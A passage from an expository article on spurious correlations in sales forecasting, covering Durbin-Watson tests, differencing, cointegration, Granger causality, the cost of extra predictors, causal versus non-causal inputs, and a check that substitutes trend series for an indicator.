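The researchers had worried about artefacts, so they removed a straight-line trend from their series. They also detrended artificial data made of independent noise around a line, and checked that the resulting correlation patterns were jagged, unlike the smooth ones in the economic data. When they presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician James Durbin asked whether they had allowed for autocorrelated errors. Another speaker, D. E. Barton, had worked on an earlier version of the data and reported that the index's two latest values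 forecast it as well as the regression did. Others objected to the lack of an economic theory, and the researchers replied that Kepler had published his laws of planetary motion without being able to explain them.

That was a fair answer to the complaint about theory, but Durbin's question mattered more. Box and Newbold (1971), in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, re-estimated the equation without assuming that the errors were independent. They added a parameter that equals 1 for independent errors and 0 for a random walk, with values in between for intermediate cases. The estimate was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.15, so the errors behaved like a random walk. The coefficient on car production fell by two-thirds, to 1.8 times its standard error, and the one on commodity prices fell to about one standard error, which left no real evidence that either series helped.

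They also showed where the smooth patterns came from. They made five random walks of 50 values from a table of random numbers, removed a straight-line trend from each, and correlated every pair at every lag. Each of the ten pairs passed the 5% test at its best lag, with absolute correlations between 0.35 and 0.79. The patterns were as smooth as the economic ones because correlations at neighbouring lags are calculated from almost the same values. Coen and colleagues had been right to run a check with artificial data, but they used the wrong kind.

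In the real data, the correlations were largest when share prices led car production, rather than the reverse. A forecast of "no change" was also more accurate than the equation at most horizons, including one quarter ahead.

Box and Newbold's experiment suggests that removing linear trends did little to protect Döring and colleagues from spurious correlations, which may be why their correlation method was so unstable.

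### Residuals and changes

Several checks on past data can expose shared drift, and the cheapest is to look at the residuals. If they stay positive for months and then negative for months, the standard error is wrong. The Durbin-Watson statistic puts a number on this:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

where eₜ is the residual in month t. It runs from 0 to 4, and independent residuals give about 2. The residuals 5, 6, 4, −4, −5, −6 give d = 0.46, while the same six numbers in the order 5, −4, 6, −5, 4, −6 give 3.14. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, d averaged 0.32 for one unrelated random walk. They concluded that a high R² with a low d shows only that the equation is wrong, whatever the R².

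A higher d doesn't rule out a spurious relationship. Granger and Newbold also tested random walks with independent noise added, which probably describe monthly sales with one-off orders better. With five unrelated inputs, d averaged 1.26, yet 90% of the regressions gave a false finding. The statistic also compares only adjacent months, so it can miss an error that recurs every December.

Another check is to run the regression on both levels and changes and compare the results. Granger and Newbold give an example from a book by D. K. Sheppard, which related UK consumption from 1947 to 1962 to the money stock and to autonomous expenditure, spending that economists treat as independent of current income. In levels, the corrected R² was 0.99 and d was 0.59. In changes, the corrected R² was −0.03 and d was 2.21. (The correction for the number of inputs can push R² below zero.) The near-perfect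 fit in levels came entirely from the upward trend in all three series. Sixteen years of data are too few to prove that money and consumption are unrelated, but they don't support the close relationship that an R² of 0.99 implies.

The changes have to be from one month to the next. Companies often prefer year-on-year changes, which also remove a stable seasonal pattern, but the year-on-year changes for two consecutive months have eleven of their twelve monthly changes in common. For a random walk, a year-on-year change is the sum of twelve random steps. Granger and colleagues simulated sums of eleven steps and found a false relation between unrelated series in 45% to 48% of cases. So a chart of year-on-year growth in sales against year-on-year growth in an indicator is nearly as misleading as a chart of levels.

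Taking changes also discards information about any lasting link between the levels, and it makes noisy data noisier. Granger and Newbold recommended it for smooth economic series but said explicitly that it was not a universal solution.

### Seasons and lags

Seasonal adjustment removes the correlation that comes from a shared yearly cycle. The program that Coen and colleagues used divides each value in a series by a moving average of the series. It then averages these ratios for each calendar month or quarter, giving recent years more weight, to get a seasonal factor. Finally, it divides each original value by the factor for its month or quarter. If December sales are 150 and the moving average is 120, the ratio is 1.25. If that is also the typical December ratio, the adjusted figure is 150/1.25 = 120.

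In the discussion of the paper, the econometrician Kenneth Wallis pointed out that such methods can remove more than the season, and that little was known about how adjusting two series separately affects the relationship between them. He preferred the usual econometric practice of leaving the data unadjusted and adding seasonal terms to the equation. This also lets the indicator account for part of the seasonal pattern in sales, if it can, but neither approach deals with drift.

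Pre-whitening deals with the smooth lag patterns that misled Coen and colleagues. The idea, which Granger and Newbold were still developing in 1974, is to remove from each series whatever its own past can predict, and to correlate only what is left. The steps are:

1. Fit an own-history model to the indicator and keep its residuals, which are the indicator's monthly surprises.
2. Do the same for sales.
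3. Check that neither set of residuals is autocorrelated.
4. Correlate the two sets at each lag, and look for values beyond about ±2/√n.
5. Build a forecasting model from the lags that stand out.

For a random walk, the best forecast from its own history is last month's value, so the forecast errors are the monthly changes. Comparing the monthly changes in two series is therefore the simplest case of pre-whitening.

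With 60 months of data, the limit in step 4 is about 0.26, so a true correlation of 0.2 between surprises would usually go unnoticed. Missing it matters little, because an indicator with that correlation would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 2%. False alarms are a bigger worry, because someone who checks every lag from 0 to 12 has roughly an even chance of finding at least one correlation beyond the limit when there is no link. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) used pre-whitening to study advertising and consumption. They treated the lag pattern only as a guide to building a model, and judged the model by its forecasts of later data.

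### When two wandering series really belong together

Working with changes would be a mistake if the levels of two series have a lasting link. Deng uses the standard illustration of a drunk walking a dog on a leash. Each path looks like a random walk, but the distance between them stays limited. Such series are cointegrated. Hendry had argued that regressions between wandering series need not be spurious. According to Deng, Granger tried to disprove this but ended up proving it, in work that led to a Nobel Prize in 2003.

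The test that Robert Engle and Granger published in 1987 goes roughly as follows. First, check that both series do wander, since the question doesn't arise otherwise. Then regress sales on the indicator in levels, and calculate the gap between actual and fitted sales each month:

gapₜ = salesₜ − a₀ − a₁ × indicatorₜ

Finally, test whether the gap tends to close, by regressing its monthly change on its previous value:

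change in gapₜ = γ × gapₜ₋₁ + errorₜ

If γ is clearly below zero, a wide gap tends to narrow and the series are cointegrated. If γ is close to zero, the gap wanders too, and the regression in levels is probably spurious. The test for whether γ is below zero needs a stricter threshold than usual, because fitting a₀ and a₁ has already made the gap as small as possible.

When the test succeeds, the levels are useful because the estimate of a₁ approaches the true value faster than in an ordinary regression, and last month's gap helps forecast next month's change in sales.

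A few years of monthly data often can't settle the matter, though, because a random walk and a slow-moving stationary series look much alike over 60 months. Cointegration also doesn't show that the indicator causes sales. A services index that stays at 55 means that business keeps growing every month, so the index's level corresponds to the growth of sales, not their level. A series like the total turnover of cleaning firms would be a better candidate for cointegration with sales of a cleaning product.

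### Does modelling the errors remove the problem?

McCallum thinks the whole problem is overstated. In his simulations with 50 values, 99.5% of the regressions between unrelated random walks had a Durbin-Watson statistic below 1. Anyone with basic training would notice this, he argues, and would estimate the equation again with autocorrelated errors:

errorₜ = ρ × errorₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

This amounts to a regression of (salesₜ − ρ × salesₜ₋₁) on (indicatorₜ − ρ × indicatorₜ₋₁). If ρ is 0, it is a regression in levels, and if ρ is 1, it is a regression in changes, so the data decide how much differencing to do. The false findings nearly disappear:

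| Number of values | False findings, errors ignored | False findings, errors modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 76.8% | 6.6% |
| 250 | 85.3% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 5.3% |

The remedy also works for stationary series with φ = 0.8, cutting false findings from 34% to 6% with 50 values. It works less well for random walks whose steps partly reverse the following month, where 17% of regressions with 50 values still gave a false finding. A more flexible error model lowered this to 14% with 50 values and 8% with 100.

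This is sound advice, and Box and Newbold had done much the same thing in 1971. It is less convincing as a reason not to worry, since Coen and colleagues had far more than basic training and still published their equation. Automated selection makes the lapse easier, because a program that selects indicators by correlation alone produces no residuals for anyone to check.

The remedy also depends on the errors having a simple form. Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016), in *A comment on 'Resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors'*, cite a 2012 reply to McCallum with evidence that his correction doesn't always work. They tested two related fixes: adding last month's value of the target as an input, and using changes instead of levels. Both did well for simple stationary series, although using changes gave false findings in 9% to 12% of cases when the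 series had little persistence. For random walks without drift, adding last month's value still gave false findings in 17% of cases at the usual t-ratio threshold of 2, and they calculated that the threshold should be about 2.7.

The worst results came from unrelated series that drifted down for the first half of the record and up for the second. Every regression that included last month's value as an input gave a false finding. Regressions on monthly changes gave one 30% to 35% of the time, and longer records didn't lower that rate. The two series had independent random steps, but their trends turned in the same month, so the average monthly change rose in both at once. A company with sales data from 2016 to 2022 probably has a turn like that in 2020, and so do most of the economic indicators it might try.

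## When can an indicator that does not cause sales still improve the forecast?

An indicator that doesn't cause sales can still improve the forecast if it carries information about something that does, and if past sales don't already contain that information. Many real indicators carry such information, but the random walks that Granger and Newbold simulated did not, however well they fitted.

### Common causes, early readings and stand-ins

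A company that sells dishwashing detergent to restaurants may be able to use drinks deliveries as an early sign of its own sales. Drinks deliveries don't cause anyone to buy detergent, but the two have a common cause in the number of diners, because a full restaurant uses more of both. If restaurants reorder drinks every week and detergent every month, an increase in diners will show up in drinks deliveries first.

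An indicator can also be an earlier measurement of the target itself. *Causal models and predictors* gives the example of predicting roof construction from housing starts, the number of homes on which builders have begun work, which is more or less an early count of roofs. The same chapter cites research in which Google search data improved forecasts of consumer spending, presumably because people look up products before buying them. Sometimes the advantage is accuracy instead of timing. A manufacturer's orders jump whenever a wholesaler fills a warehouse, so checkout data from shops may measure demand more accurately than the manufacturer's own orders.

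Other indicators stand in for something that nobody records, such as the competition between bidders that pushes up prices in online auctions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, notes that the number of bidders partway through an auction helps to predict the final price, and suggests that some forecasting models are picking up competition. The count is only a rough measure of competition, since two determined bidders can push a price higher than ten casual ones. It also can't be used in a forecast made before the auction opens.

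### How much a common cause can help

The gain from a common cause is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let z be the number of diners, y next month's detergent sales and x this month's drinks deliveries, all measured as deviations from their averages:

y = z + u

x = z + e

Here u is the part of sales unrelated to diners, and e is the measurement error in x. The variables z, u and e are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25.

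Without x, the best forecast of y is its average, which is zero. The mean squared error is then the variance of y, 1 + 1 = 2.0.

With x, the forecast is b × x for some coefficient b. The error is

y − bx = (1 − b)z + u − be

so the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + 1 + 0.25b². This is smallest at b = 0.8, where it equals 0.04 + 1 + 0.16 = 1.2. The coefficient is below 1 because part of every movement in x is measurement error. Even a perfect count of diners would only bring the error down to 1.0, so this indicator achieves 80% of the possible gain.

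The calculation does not require x to affect y. If the detergent company paid for extra drinks deliveries, x and the forecast would rise, but sales would not.

The gain of 40% assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about z, which is rarely true. Suppose the number of diners has been at its present level for n months. Each of those months of sales is also a measurement of z, with an error variance of 1. Measurements count in inverse proportion to their error variance, so a month of sales has a weight of 1 and the indicator a weight of 4. The mean squared error of the best forecast is then

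1 + 1/(1 + n + 4) with the indicator, and 1 + 1/(1 + n) without it.

| Months of sales that reflect the present z | Error without x | Error with x | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 22% |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 2% |

The correlation between x and y is 0.63 in every row, but after a quiet year the indicator barely improves the forecast. It helps most when the common cause has just changed and sales do not yet reflect the change. The reopening of April 2021 may have been such a moment for the services index.

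### Granger's test

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, built this condition into a definition of causality. One series causes another if the best forecast from all the information in the universe has a smaller error variance than the best forecast from everything except the first series. Granger admitted that the universe was a "completely unreal" requirement and replaced it with whatever set of series the researcher has. For sales and one indicator, the condition becomes

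error variance (past sales and past indicator) < error variance (past sales only)

To test it, a forecaster would usually go through these steps:

1. Choose a number of lags, m, and regress sales on their own last m values. Call the sum of squared residuals S₀.
2. Add the last m values of the indicator and fit the equation again. Call the new sum S₁.
3. Calculate F = [(S₀ − S₁)/m] / [S₁/(n − 2m − 1)], where n is the number of months.
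4. Compare F with the threshold for the chosen significance level.

Suppose that, with 60 months of data and two lags, the indicator cuts the sum of squared residuals from 1,000 to 900. Then F = 50/16.4, or about 3.1, just below the 5% threshold of about 3.2, so a 10% reduction from two extra coefficients could easily be luck. The threshold is valid only if the series are stationary and the residuals independent. Yule's correlations were misleading because his data did not meet these conditions.

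Econometricians say that an indicator which passes "Granger-causes" sales. The phrase is misleading, because drinks deliveries would pass without causing sales. Granger gave almost the same example, in which a hidden factor A drives a target and two other series measure A. Each series passes when tested alone, but Granger concluded that only A is the cause. The paper adds that neither series would pass once both are included, which seems to be a mistake. If their measurement errors are independent, the two series together measure A better than either does alone, so each still lowers the forecast error. In the restaurant example, adding a second indicator as good as the first would cut the error from 1.20 to 1.11.

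Granger called this result "spurious causality", which arises when the researcher leaves out a third series that drives the other two. The improvement is still real for a forecaster who can't observe A. Weather forecasts likewise help to predict the weather without causing it.

A real cause of sales can also fail the test. If advertising affects sales within two weeks, monthly figures will show the two moving in the same month, and last month's advertising will add nothing to the forecast. Granger thought that many same-month links between economic series would show up as lagged links if statisticians recorded the data more often.

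The standard test also fits and judges the equation on the same months. *Granger causality*, a later paper on the concept, describes this as the usual way to make the definition workable and discusses its drawbacks. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) fitted their models on earlier data and judged them on later data, and couldn't show that advertising helps to predict total consumer spending. They did find some evidence that spending helps to predict advertising, perhaps because companies base their advertising budgets on their sales.

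### What an extra coefficient costs

An indicator can have a real link with sales and still make the forecast worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the link from limited data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, work out the break-even point. Suppose the true error variance is σ² and there are T months of training data. Then, approximately:

- Including the indicator adds σ²/T to the expected squared error, because its estimated coefficient is never exactly right.
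- Leaving it out adds ψ²σ²/T, where ψ is the true t-ratio, the coefficient's true value divided by its typical estimation error.

An indicator is worth including if ψ² is above about 1. With 50 months of data, each extra coefficient raises the expected squared error by 2%, and an indicator with a weak effect reduces it by less than that. To improve the forecast, the indicator's true correlation with the part of sales that the rest of the model leaves unexplained must be above about 1/√T, where T is the number of months of data. That threshold is about 0.14 for 50 months and 0.19 for 28.

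Each useless indicator adds to the expected error. If the 18 indicators that Döring and colleagues picked by judgement were all useless, they would raise the expected squared error by at least 64% with 28 months of data. The true increase would be much higher, because the approximation breaks down when there are nearly as many coefficients as months.

Nobody knows ψ, so the forecaster has to use the estimated t-ratio, and chance inflates its square by about 1 on average. If the true squared t-ratio is 1, the estimated one is therefore about 2 on average. Castle and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should keep an indicator if its estimated t-ratio is beyond about ±1.4, which corresponds to a significance level of 16% rather than the usual, stricter 5%.

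The journal version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* tabulates each policy's expected squared error with 50 months of data. The errors are relative to a model that always includes the indicator, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| True t-ratio (ψ) | Always leave out | Keep if significant at 5% | Keep if significant at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
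| 2 | 1.060 | 1.027 | 1.016 |
| 3 | 1.158 | 1.023 | 1.008 |
| 4 | 1.295 | 1.006 | 1.001 |

With a single candidate indicator, the choice of significance level barely matters. Leaving out a strong indicator worsens the forecast by up to 30%, while including a useless one worsens it by about 2%.

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, start from the same trade-off and recommend a stricter threshold than usual. The ordinary test at the 10% level rejects "no effect" when the squared t-ratio is above 2.706. Because a real effect can still be too weak to be worth estimating, they test whether it is strong enough to improve the forecast. That raises the threshold to 5.217, or a t-ratio of about 2.3.

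The two recommendations differ because they answer different questions. Castle and colleagues look for the point where keeping the indicator and dropping it forecast equally well, while Clark and McCracken require evidence that the indicator improves the forecast before keeping it. The looser rule makes sense for a few candidates, each chosen for a good reason. The stricter rule seems safer for a long list of indicators from a statistical office, most of which are probably useless, and Castle and colleagues point out that the 16% threshold lets in more irrelevant variables.

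Weak effects also explain why a false model can forecast better than a true one. Shmueli splits the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

An analyst explaining sales tries to remove bias by including every real cause, whereas a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias in return for less variance. According to Shmueli, leaving out a true cause is most likely to improve the forecast when the data are noisy, the cause's effect is small, the inputs are highly correlated or there are few observations. A company with four years of monthly sales often faces all four conditions.

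### Do causal inputs forecast more reliably?

The case for causal inputs is that they should keep working when circumstances change. In the restaurant example, suppose the drinks wholesaler loses a big customer to a competitor, and x falls by 2 while the number of diners stays the same. The forecast falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the expected squared error rises from 1.2 to about 3.8, which is worse than the 2.0 from ignoring the indicator. The wholesaler's loss would not have affected a direct count of diners.

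Answering what-if questions also requires knowing what causes sales. *Causal models and predictors* warns against using its advertising regression to plan budgets, since higher sales may have led to bigger budgets. *Correlation, causation and forecasting* describes a company that gained a competitor in January 2008, just as the economy began to decline. A model can forecast the company's sales without separating the two effects, but predicting sales if the economy recovered and the competitor stayed requires separating them.

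It is much less clear whether causal inputs give better ordinary forecasts. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, argue that the traditional preference for causal models assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays the same. The causal model forecasts best if both assumptions hold, but they conclude that causal variables "cannot be proved to help a model's forecasts" if the economy shifts in ways the model doesn't include.

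A shift in average sales shows why. Suppose a product sells an average of 100 units a month, with independent monthly noise that has a variance of 25. A correct causal model has an expected squared error of about 25, while a forecast of "same as last month" has 50 because its error includes two months' noise. Then a major customer leaves and the average drops to 80, but none of the model's inputs change. Both forecasts miss the first month. After that, the no-change forecast's expected squared error returns to 50, while the causal model keeps forecasting 100 and has an expected squared error of 25 + 20² = 425 until someone re-estimates it.

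Hendry and Clements cite a comparison at Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. Crude extrapolation was more accurate than the bank's economic model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve quarters.

The non-causal forecasts that do well after a shift are mostly own-history forecasts, which adapt because they start from the latest sales figure. Their success doesn't show that an indicator will help just because it correlates with sales. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, thinks that adding a composite leading indicator (an index built from several early-moving series) to an economic model may do harm, because the index is unlikely to shift in step with the target.

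In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, when a shift affected only irrelevant indicators, including them made forecasts less accurate, and a forecast from the target's own history was almost always better. When the shift affected relevant indicators, and so the target as well, including them made forecasts substantially more accurate. The effect of a shift after the forecast was made mostly outweighed the choice of model, unless the forecaster knew the indicators' future values.

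*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* proposes a compromise that combines the causal information with a more adaptable method. One simple way is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example, the model's forecast was 20 units too high in the first month after the customer left, so the forecaster subtracts 20 from the next forecast. The correction makes forecasts noisier in stable periods.

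Shmueli argues on practical grounds that forecasters should choose inputs by how closely they are associated with the target, how good the data are, and whether the values will be available in time, rather than by whether they cause it. Barrel characteristics help explain a wine's quality, but they are not yet known to someone forecasting it while the grapes are still on the vine.

The largest direct comparison comes from machine learning. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt trained models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, then tested them in a different setting, such as another population group. They used the research literature to sort each task's inputs by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as a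 consequence.

In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models with every available input were more accurate than models with only the causes of the target, in both the old setting and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting. Adding consequences of the target to the causes improved accuracy in new settings. Nastl and Hardt say this doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that causal models do best under the worst possible change. In their artificial data, the causal models were more accurate only after a strong shift.

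In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, had the links with the target that changed most between settings, while many non-causal inputs had links that hardly changed. Because a true causal link should be stable, they argue that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden common causes. They also simulated a task with one causal input and several others. Using all the inputs gave better predictions while the links stayed the same, but using only the causal input was better when the other links reversed.

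This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. If researchers who consult the medical and social science literature can't reliably pick out the stable inputs, a sales department probably can't either. Both sides agree that the answer depends on how strongly the non-causal links change, which nobody knows in advance.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a regression with plenty of old data, a few observations from the new situation, and several candidate sets of inputs that might have stable links to the outcome. They prove that the new data can identify the best candidate only if its advantage in squared error is large enough. Doubling the new data halves the required advantage. Below that limit, no method can reliably exploit the causal knowledge. Causal knowledge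 is most useful after large shifts because they tend to create large differences between the candidates.

The proof assumes independent observations. Monthly sales are usually autocorrelated, so a company would probably need more months of data than the proof implies. With only three or four months of sales since a shift, it could recognize a model that had failed badly, but it couldn't tell which of two reasonable models was slightly better.

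## How can a similar trend stand in for a real signal?

A regression rescales its input, so if sales and an index have both risen steadily, some multiple of the index will closely match past sales, whatever the index measures. The forecast stays accurate as long as both trends last. This may be how the services index lowered the forecast error for cleaning products.

### An index that rises half as fast as sales

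Suppose a product sells 200 units a month at the start and sales grow by 1 unit a month. An unrelated index starts at 20 and rises by 0.5 points a month. After t months,

sales = 200 + t and index = 20 + 0.5t

so a regression finds a perfect fit:

sales = 160 + 2 × index

After 60 months the index is at 50 and sales are at 260. If both keep rising, the index reaches 56 a year later and the forecast of 272 is exactly right. If the index stays at 50 while sales keep growing, the forecast stays at 260 and is 12 units too low after a year. The average error over the twelve months is 6.5 units.

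More generally, let sales grow by g a month and the index by k a month in the training data. The coefficient is then g/k. If the growth rates after the forecast origin are g′ and k′, the error after h months (actual minus forecast) is

error = h × (g′ − (g/k) × k′)

In the example, this is 12 × (1 − 2 × 0) = 12. The error is zero if nothing changes, or if the index's growth and sales growth change in the same proportion. A real signal should tend to change in proportion to sales, but an unrelated index would do so only by luck. An index that barely moved in the training months is especially risky because its coefficient is large. With k = 0.05, the coefficient is 20, so a one-point move in the index shifts the forecast by 20 units.

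Real series are noisy, so suppose both sales and the index scatter around their trend lines with a standard deviation of 1, and the training record is long enough to estimate the coefficients precisely. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the forecasts over the next twelve months.

| Forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last month's sales | 7.5 |
| Regression on the index, using its actual later readings | 2.2 |
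| Straight line through past sales | 1.0 |

The straight line has a lower error than the regression on the index, because the unrelated index here only tracks time with added noise, and the regression multiplies that noise by 2 and adds it to the forecast. A forecaster who compares only the top two rows will miss this and conclude that the index cuts the error by 70%.

### What a straight-line extension leaves of the index

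In the cleaning-products study the substitution is more complete, because the SARIMAX forecasts relied on straight-line extensions of the indicators. Döring and colleagues ran the model in a Python library, and the documentation from statsmodels sets out how an indicator enters it:

salesₜ = β × indexₜ + uₜ

Here u is the part of sales that the index doesn't account for, and the model forecasts it from its own history. If the extended index is c + k × h at h months ahead, its direct contribution to the forecast is

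β × c + β × k × h

This is a straight line with slope β × k. The slumps, recoveries and turning points in the index's history have been reduced to two numbers, c and k. With β = 0.4 and k = 0.25, the index raises the forecast by 0.1 a month, or 1.2 over a year. Any other series with the same coefficient and fitted slope would raise it at the same rate, whether it measured hotel bookings or rainfall. A falling series with a negative coefficient would also raise the forecast.

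A drift term would also add a steady rise to the forecast, but statsmodels doesn't include one by default. Döring and colleagues show one in their equation but don't say whether they switched it on. If they left the default, the index may have supplied a steady rise that the model otherwise lacked. The index wasn't the only possible source of growth, though. A model with 62 past changes can prolong recent growth by itself, and the forecast without the index already rose strongly.

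The index could still affect the forecast indirectly. Its history determines β and changes the past values of u that the model extrapolates from. The fitted line may not pass through the last actual reading, so the forecast can jump up or down in the first month. These effects are hard to estimate without the data, but none of them reflects new information about the twelve months ahead.

The published equation also differs from the software's documentation. Döring and colleagues write the model with the *level* of the index acting on the *change* in sales, so even a flat index could make the forecast rise steadily, and a rising one would make it curve upwards. In the documentation, the level of the index acts on the level of sales, which is probably closer to what the program calculated.

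The index lowered the MAE by 0.71 points. Adding a line that starts from zero and rises by δ points a month would shift the twelve forecasts by 6.5 × δ on average, and no month's error can fall by more than its shift. To match the index's gain, δ would therefore have to be at least 0.71/6.5, or about 0.11 points a month, on a scale that probably runs from 0 to 100. That slope would be enough if the original forecast was too low in every month, but it would have to be steeper if the forecast was too high in some months.

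This argument applies only to SARIMAX. NeuralProphet uses past values of each indicator and has its own trend component, so a missing trend is a less likely explanation for its gains.

### Trends as a way of describing other trends

Econometricians disagree somewhat about how harshly to judge such regressions. In *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions*, Phillips (1998) showed that a regression of one random walk on unrelated ones can validly describe the first walk's past path, much as map coordinates can describe a river's route without explaining why it runs there.

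The mathematics starts from a way of writing a random walk as a sum of smooth curves. Let r run from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end. Over a long record, a suitably scaled random walk behaves like

W(r) = Σ ξₖ × √2 × sin((k − ½)πr) / ((k − ½)π), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where the ξₖ are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The curve for k = 1 moves in one direction from the start of the record to the end, flattening as it goes. On average it accounts for 81% of the walk's squared distance from its starting point, and the first three curves together account for 93%. Two unrelated random walks are therefore, to a large extent, different amounts of the same curve. That is why one can describe the other so well.

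Phillips, in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics*, extends the warning about inflated t-ratios to any trend function fitted to trending data, whether or not the function has the right form. The paper's summary is that "no one understands trends, but everyone sees them in the data". On this view, the large t-ratio correctly indicates that sales have a trend which the index can describe, but it doesn't show that the index has anything to do with sales.

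A curve that fits the past may still forecast badly, because the amounts ξₖ are known only once the record is complete and apply only to that period. Past r = 1, the main curve turns back towards zero because it is a sine wave. The best forecast of a driftless random walk is its last value, so the predicted reversal would be an artefact of using sine waves. Phillips acknowledged this limit in 1998, writing that such representations "do not take the place of temporal predictive models".

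### When spurious regressions forecast well

Martínez-Rivera, Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2012), in *Spurious forecasts?*, found an exception. They proved that a regression between unrelated series can forecast about as well as a correct one, in the sense that several standard measures of error behave the same way as the record grows. The conditions are fairly strict:

- Both series must scatter around a straight line or a constant, and the scatter must not wander. Random walks don't qualify.
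- Neither trend may change, unless the regression includes a term for the change.
- The forecaster must know the later values of the indicator, which makes these ex post forecasts.

For straight-line trends the forecast error tends towards

error = (noise in the target) − (g/k) × (noise in the indicator)

with g and k the two slopes as before. The average error is zero, so the forecasts aren't biased, but the indicator's noise makes them less accurate. The simulations show by how much. Each figure is an average RMSE from 10,000 runs in which the target's own noise had a standard deviation of 1.

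| Number of values | Correct regression | Unrelated, straight-line trends | Unrelated random walks | Unrelated, trends that change at different dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.89 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.63 | 6.30 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4.18 | 15.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 8.25 | 59.84 |

"As well as" therefore overstates the result. The spurious regression's error stays about 41% above the correct one's, however long the record, because the two slopes were equal and √(1² + 1²) is 1.41. The theorem establishes that this gap doesn't grow in the case it covers, but the gap does grow for random walks and for trends with unmodelled changes. The errors also appear to have been measured on the data used for fitting, since the correct regression's error at 50 values is slightly below the size of the noise. Errors on later data would be larger, particularly for random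 walks.

The researchers then forecast the UK's gross domestic product (GDP) with an artificial, computer-generated series that rose by 0.01 a quarter, with a little random noise. They regressed the logarithm of GDP from 1981 to 2001 on this series, with extra terms for a change in level and trend in 1990. R² was 0.99 and the t-ratio on the artificial series was 39. The forecasts for the following 24 quarters were very close to the actual figures.

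The coefficient on the artificial series was 0.87, which gives growth of 0.87% a quarter, and the term for the 1990 change subtracts 0.2 points. The equation thus forecasts growth of about 0.67% a quarter, or 2.7% a year. It forecast well because Britain's economy grew at roughly that steady rate until 2007, and a straight trend line would have done just as well. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues warn that another undetected break would spoil the forecasts and mention 2008–09 as a possible one.

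So the theorem is a poor argument for using unrelated indicators. It compares a spurious regression with the correct one but leaves out the obvious alternative, a straight line through the target's past values. Under the theorem's conditions, that line is as accurate as the correct regression and needs no later values of any variable.

### A significant predictor that loses to a plain average

Trending indicators can mislead even when the target has no trend. Marmer (2004), in *Nonlinearity, Nonstationarity and Spurious Forecasts*, studied a target that depends on a wandering indicator only when the indicator is near a particular value. In one simulation, the indicator *z* is a random walk that starts at zero. The target is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, raised by *a* in the period after *z* lies between 0 and 1.

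A random walk drifts out of that band and rarely returns. It spends roughly 7% of the first 100 periods there, but roughly 0.8% of the first 10,000. A straight-line regression on z is therefore nearly useless for forecasting, and Marmer proved that its slope shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

The boosted periods sit at one end of the range that z has covered, so the fitted line tilts a little, and the usual test often finds the tilt significant. With 100 observations and a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time, Marmer found apparent predictive power in about 20% of simulations when the boost was 2, and usually in more than half when it was 8. These weren't all false alarms, because z does carry some information, but it didn't improve the forecasts. When Marmer fitted the regression to 100 observations and forecast the next 100, the plain average of past values had the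 smaller squared error in 66% to 69% of simulations with this kind of boost.

The paper's example from real data is the dividend-price ratio, which investors have long used to predict share returns. The ratio behaves much like a random walk, while returns fluctuate around a constant. On monthly American data from 1946 to 2000, the ordinary test fell just short of significance at the 5% level, but a version corrected for the link between the regression errors and the ratio was significant. Marmer then fitted the regression on the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the data and forecast the rest. In all three cases, the regression forecast returns less accurately than the average of past returns did.

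Marmer's remedy was to transform the ratio so that extreme values have almost no effect. The transformed ratio beat the average on all three splits, but by margins that could easily be due to chance. For a sales forecaster, the more useful lesson is to include a plain average in the comparison when a product's sales are flat, just as one would include a trend line when they are growing.

### The substitution check

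These results suggest an easy test for any indicator that seems to improve a forecast. The forecaster replaces the indicator with a series that has a similar trend but can't contain any information about sales, then checks whether the improvement remains.

1. Record the test error of the model without the indicator, and with it.
2. Replace the indicator with a time trend, the series 1, 2, 3 and so on. Keep the forecast origin, the training months and the model's settings the same.
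3. Remove the time trend and add a drift term to the own-history model.
4. Replace the indicator with unrelated trending series. These can be real, such as another country's population, or simulated random walks with the indicator's average step and typical step size. Use a few hundred if the computer allows, and extend each one by the same rule as the original.
5. See where the indicator's error falls among those of its replacements.

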